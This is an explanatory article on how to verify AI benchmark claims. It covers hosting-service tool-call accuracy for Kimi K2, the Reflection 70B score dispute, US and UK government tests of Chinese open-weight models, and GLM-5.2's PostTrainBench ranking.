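The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many testers use a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. Moonshot began checking these companies after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls, which are requests a model makes to run an outside program such as a search engine. A tool call has to follow a set format, or the program can't read it.

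Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each service. The table shows the share of tool calls in the correct format on November 15, 2025, for some of the services in both sets of results. vLLM and SGLang are serving programs, not companies.

| Host or program | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 96.5% | 100% |
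| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| SGLang | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |

Differences this large could easily ruin an agent benchmark. If a task takes ten tool calls and each has a 72% chance of being valid, all ten will be valid about 4% of the time. Most harnesses let a model try again after an error, which reduces the effect but uses up the model's budget. The results for DeepInfra and AtlasCloud show that a host's record with one model is a poor guide to how well it will run another.

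Moonshot also checked whether each host's model called a tool on the same requests as its own service did. It combined two shares: P, the share of the host's tool calls that matched one by Moonshot's service, and R, the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host matched. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because the model's answers are partly random, even Moonshot's own service averaged only 76% on this measure for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905 in repeated tests. Moonshot therefore accepted scores above 73% for K2 Thinking and 80% for K2 0905. On K2 0905, Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's service. Groq scored 69.5% even though all its calls were in the correct format, so a host can pass the format check and still run a model that behaves differently.

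Moonshot competes with these companies to sell access to Kimi, and it chose its own service as the standard. That service also corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, a step that other hosts had to learn about and add. But Moonshot published half of the test requests along with the script, so a host that disputes its result can repeat much of the test.

In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6, after finding that differences between hosts were widespread. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Outsiders can use the included reference scores for Moonshot's own service as a control, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025 averaged over 32 attempts. Testers who rely on a host should run such a control there and name the host next to the score.

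### Reflection 70B

People testing Reflection 70B in September 2024 had to deal with doubts about the model's files, an unreliable hosted service and faulty scoring code at the same time. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced the model on September 5. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he said had learned to check its reasoning before answering. Shumer called it "the world's top open-source model" and wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", as Davison recounts in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

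Two days later, Artificial Analysis found that the model seemed to perform worse than the Llama model it was based on, according to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*. The first explanation was that something was wrong with the uploaded weights, which appeared to behave like the older Llama 3. Shumer restarted the training and promised new files.

Some users tried a hosted version instead and found signs that it was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as The Decoder reported in *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). Even without that suspicion, good results from the hosted version would have been weak evidence of how well the downloadable files performed.

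On September 10 Shumer apologised, writing "I got ahead of myself", but did not clearly explain the discrepancies. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, acknowledged that the scores had not been reproducible (Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024)). Shumer later disclosed a small investment in Glaive.

Chaudhary published a post-mortem in early October, along with the weights, training data and evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the original and revised scores.

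| Benchmark | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the code that handled responses from an outside service during scoring. This plausibly explains the drops on MATH and GSM8K, which are too large to be chance. Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed. The objection is weakest for HumanEval, where the two-point drop amounts to about three of the 164 problems.

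The bug barely affected MMLU, so it can't explain why Artificial Analysis had measured an MMLU score no better than Llama 3's. Faulty uploaded weights could explain that score, but then outsiders needed proof that the October files were the model behind the September claims. No one could prove this, because Shumer and Chaudhary hadn't published a fixed, working copy at launch. A Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a replacement.

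The same doubt applies to the hosted version. Chaudhary denied that it had ever used Claude and said he could reproduce some of the answers in which the model seemed to identify itself as Claude. A model trained on text from Claude might well give such answers, but so might a replacement model trained to give them. Fraud therefore remains unproven, but the original claim was clearly wrong, and Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". Chaudhary produced the revised scores himself, and Shumer was still trying to reproduce them.

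Chaudhary admitted that the two hadn't checked before launch whether other people could download and run the model. That check would probably have delayed the announcement by a few days at most.

Releasing the training data and scripts let outsiders examine the method as well as the model, which is unusual. Of the 40 reports on open-weight models that Türkoğlu studied, only one disclosed all three of the data mixture, the number of training tokens and the computation, and only four mentioned more than one training run. Re-running a benchmark can confirm that a model performs well, but not that the developer's new technique is the reason.

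### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has since tested several Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. On GPQA Diamond, its results are close to the published scores. The scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from CAISI and from DeepSeek (via NVIDIA's model catalogue). The other published scores come from Z.ai's launch table, which AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2* reprints. CAISI reports margins of one standard error.

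| Model | Published score | CAISI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.2% | 91.4% ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.1% | 90.4% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.5% ± 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.6% | 90.9% ± 2.0 |

This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI used GPQA Diamond as its control for both Chinese models. If a score had come out low, CAISI would have looked first for a fault in its own setup. Still, the results give no reason to think that Z.ai or DeepSeek invented or inflated these scores.

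CAISI disagrees with both companies about how their models compare with American ones. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on three tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
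| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 46% |

To combine its benchmarks, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then fits these values to all the results and converts them to a rating. V4 Pro's rating was 800 and Opus 4.6's was 999, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time. The single rating hides a lot of variation. For example, V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

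Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI measured it at 41.7% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. DeepSeek and Z.ai may have chosen benchmarks that suit their models, or trained for those benchmarks. But rankings can also change with the choice of tasks, even when no one has tuned a model for them, and CAISI's harness may suit some models better than others.

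CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. It is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when the institute published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The institute has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's page on the centre. In October 2026 the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

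This interest could affect the choice of tests and headlines more easily than a score on a public benchmark, which others can repeat. CAISI reduced the risk of a biased choice of tests by fixing its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results. It has also published findings that favour Chinese companies, judging GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and finding V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. PortBench deserves more caution because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private. CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the American models for its GLM-5.2 capability tests, so customers may not get the same performance from them, especially in cybersecurity.

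UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. This broadly agrees with CAISI, which had likened GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The agreement is only a partial check, because the two institutes work together and may share some blind spots.

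The institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, which made their overall estimate less certain. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's report earlier that month gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so even one institute's scores for the same weights can apparently shift by a few points.

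### GLM-5.2 on PostTrainBench

GLM-5.2 did surprisingly well on PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can improve other models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that it ranked first, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Fable and GPT-5.5 struggled for reasons he couldn't explain. Even if the ranking holds up in repeated runs, readers still have to decide how much it shows about the model's wider ability.

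*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on a single GPU. The agent has to find training data, write the training code, fix whatever breaks and submit an improved model. The overall score is a weighted average over four base models and seven benchmarks.

There are good reasons to take the result seriously. The work is long and open-ended, resembles part of what AI researchers do, and lets the agent choose its own method. GLM-5.2 also did well on other outside programming tests. It came third on FrontierSWE, just behind Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5.

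Each run rewards success on a single benchmark. One agent trained Google's small Gemma model to 89% on a test of function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. But Google had to build a model that could also chat, write code and refuse harmful requests, while the agent only had to improve the test score. Function calling also has an outsized effect on the ranking, because the best agents improve its scores far more than any others. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the function-calling score from 1.5% to 75.9%, but the competition mathematics score only from 1.7% to 5.0%.

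The harness can affect a score more than the model does. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) cites several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent a more structured way of working. It also provides similar tasks for training models directly. There is no evidence that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 for this benchmark, but training on similar tasks could produce a high score.

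A small lead may also be due to chance. Rank and colleagues repeated the full test three times for the leading agents, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 4.5 points. They ran GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, only once, and it scored 13.9%.

Mowshowitz concluded more broadly from GLM-5.2's results, in the LessWrong version of *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*: "The less targetable the benchmark, the worse the performance". That fits CAISI's finding on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.2 41.7%. GLM-5.2's result on PostTrainBench fits the pattern less well, since that benchmark was still fairly new and developers had less time to tune for it. The model may just be very good at the work PostTrainBench tests. A customer who wants to fine-tune small models could reasonably try GLM-5.2 first, but one who needs to rewrite old software in a new language should pay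 more attention to the 36-point gap on PortBench.
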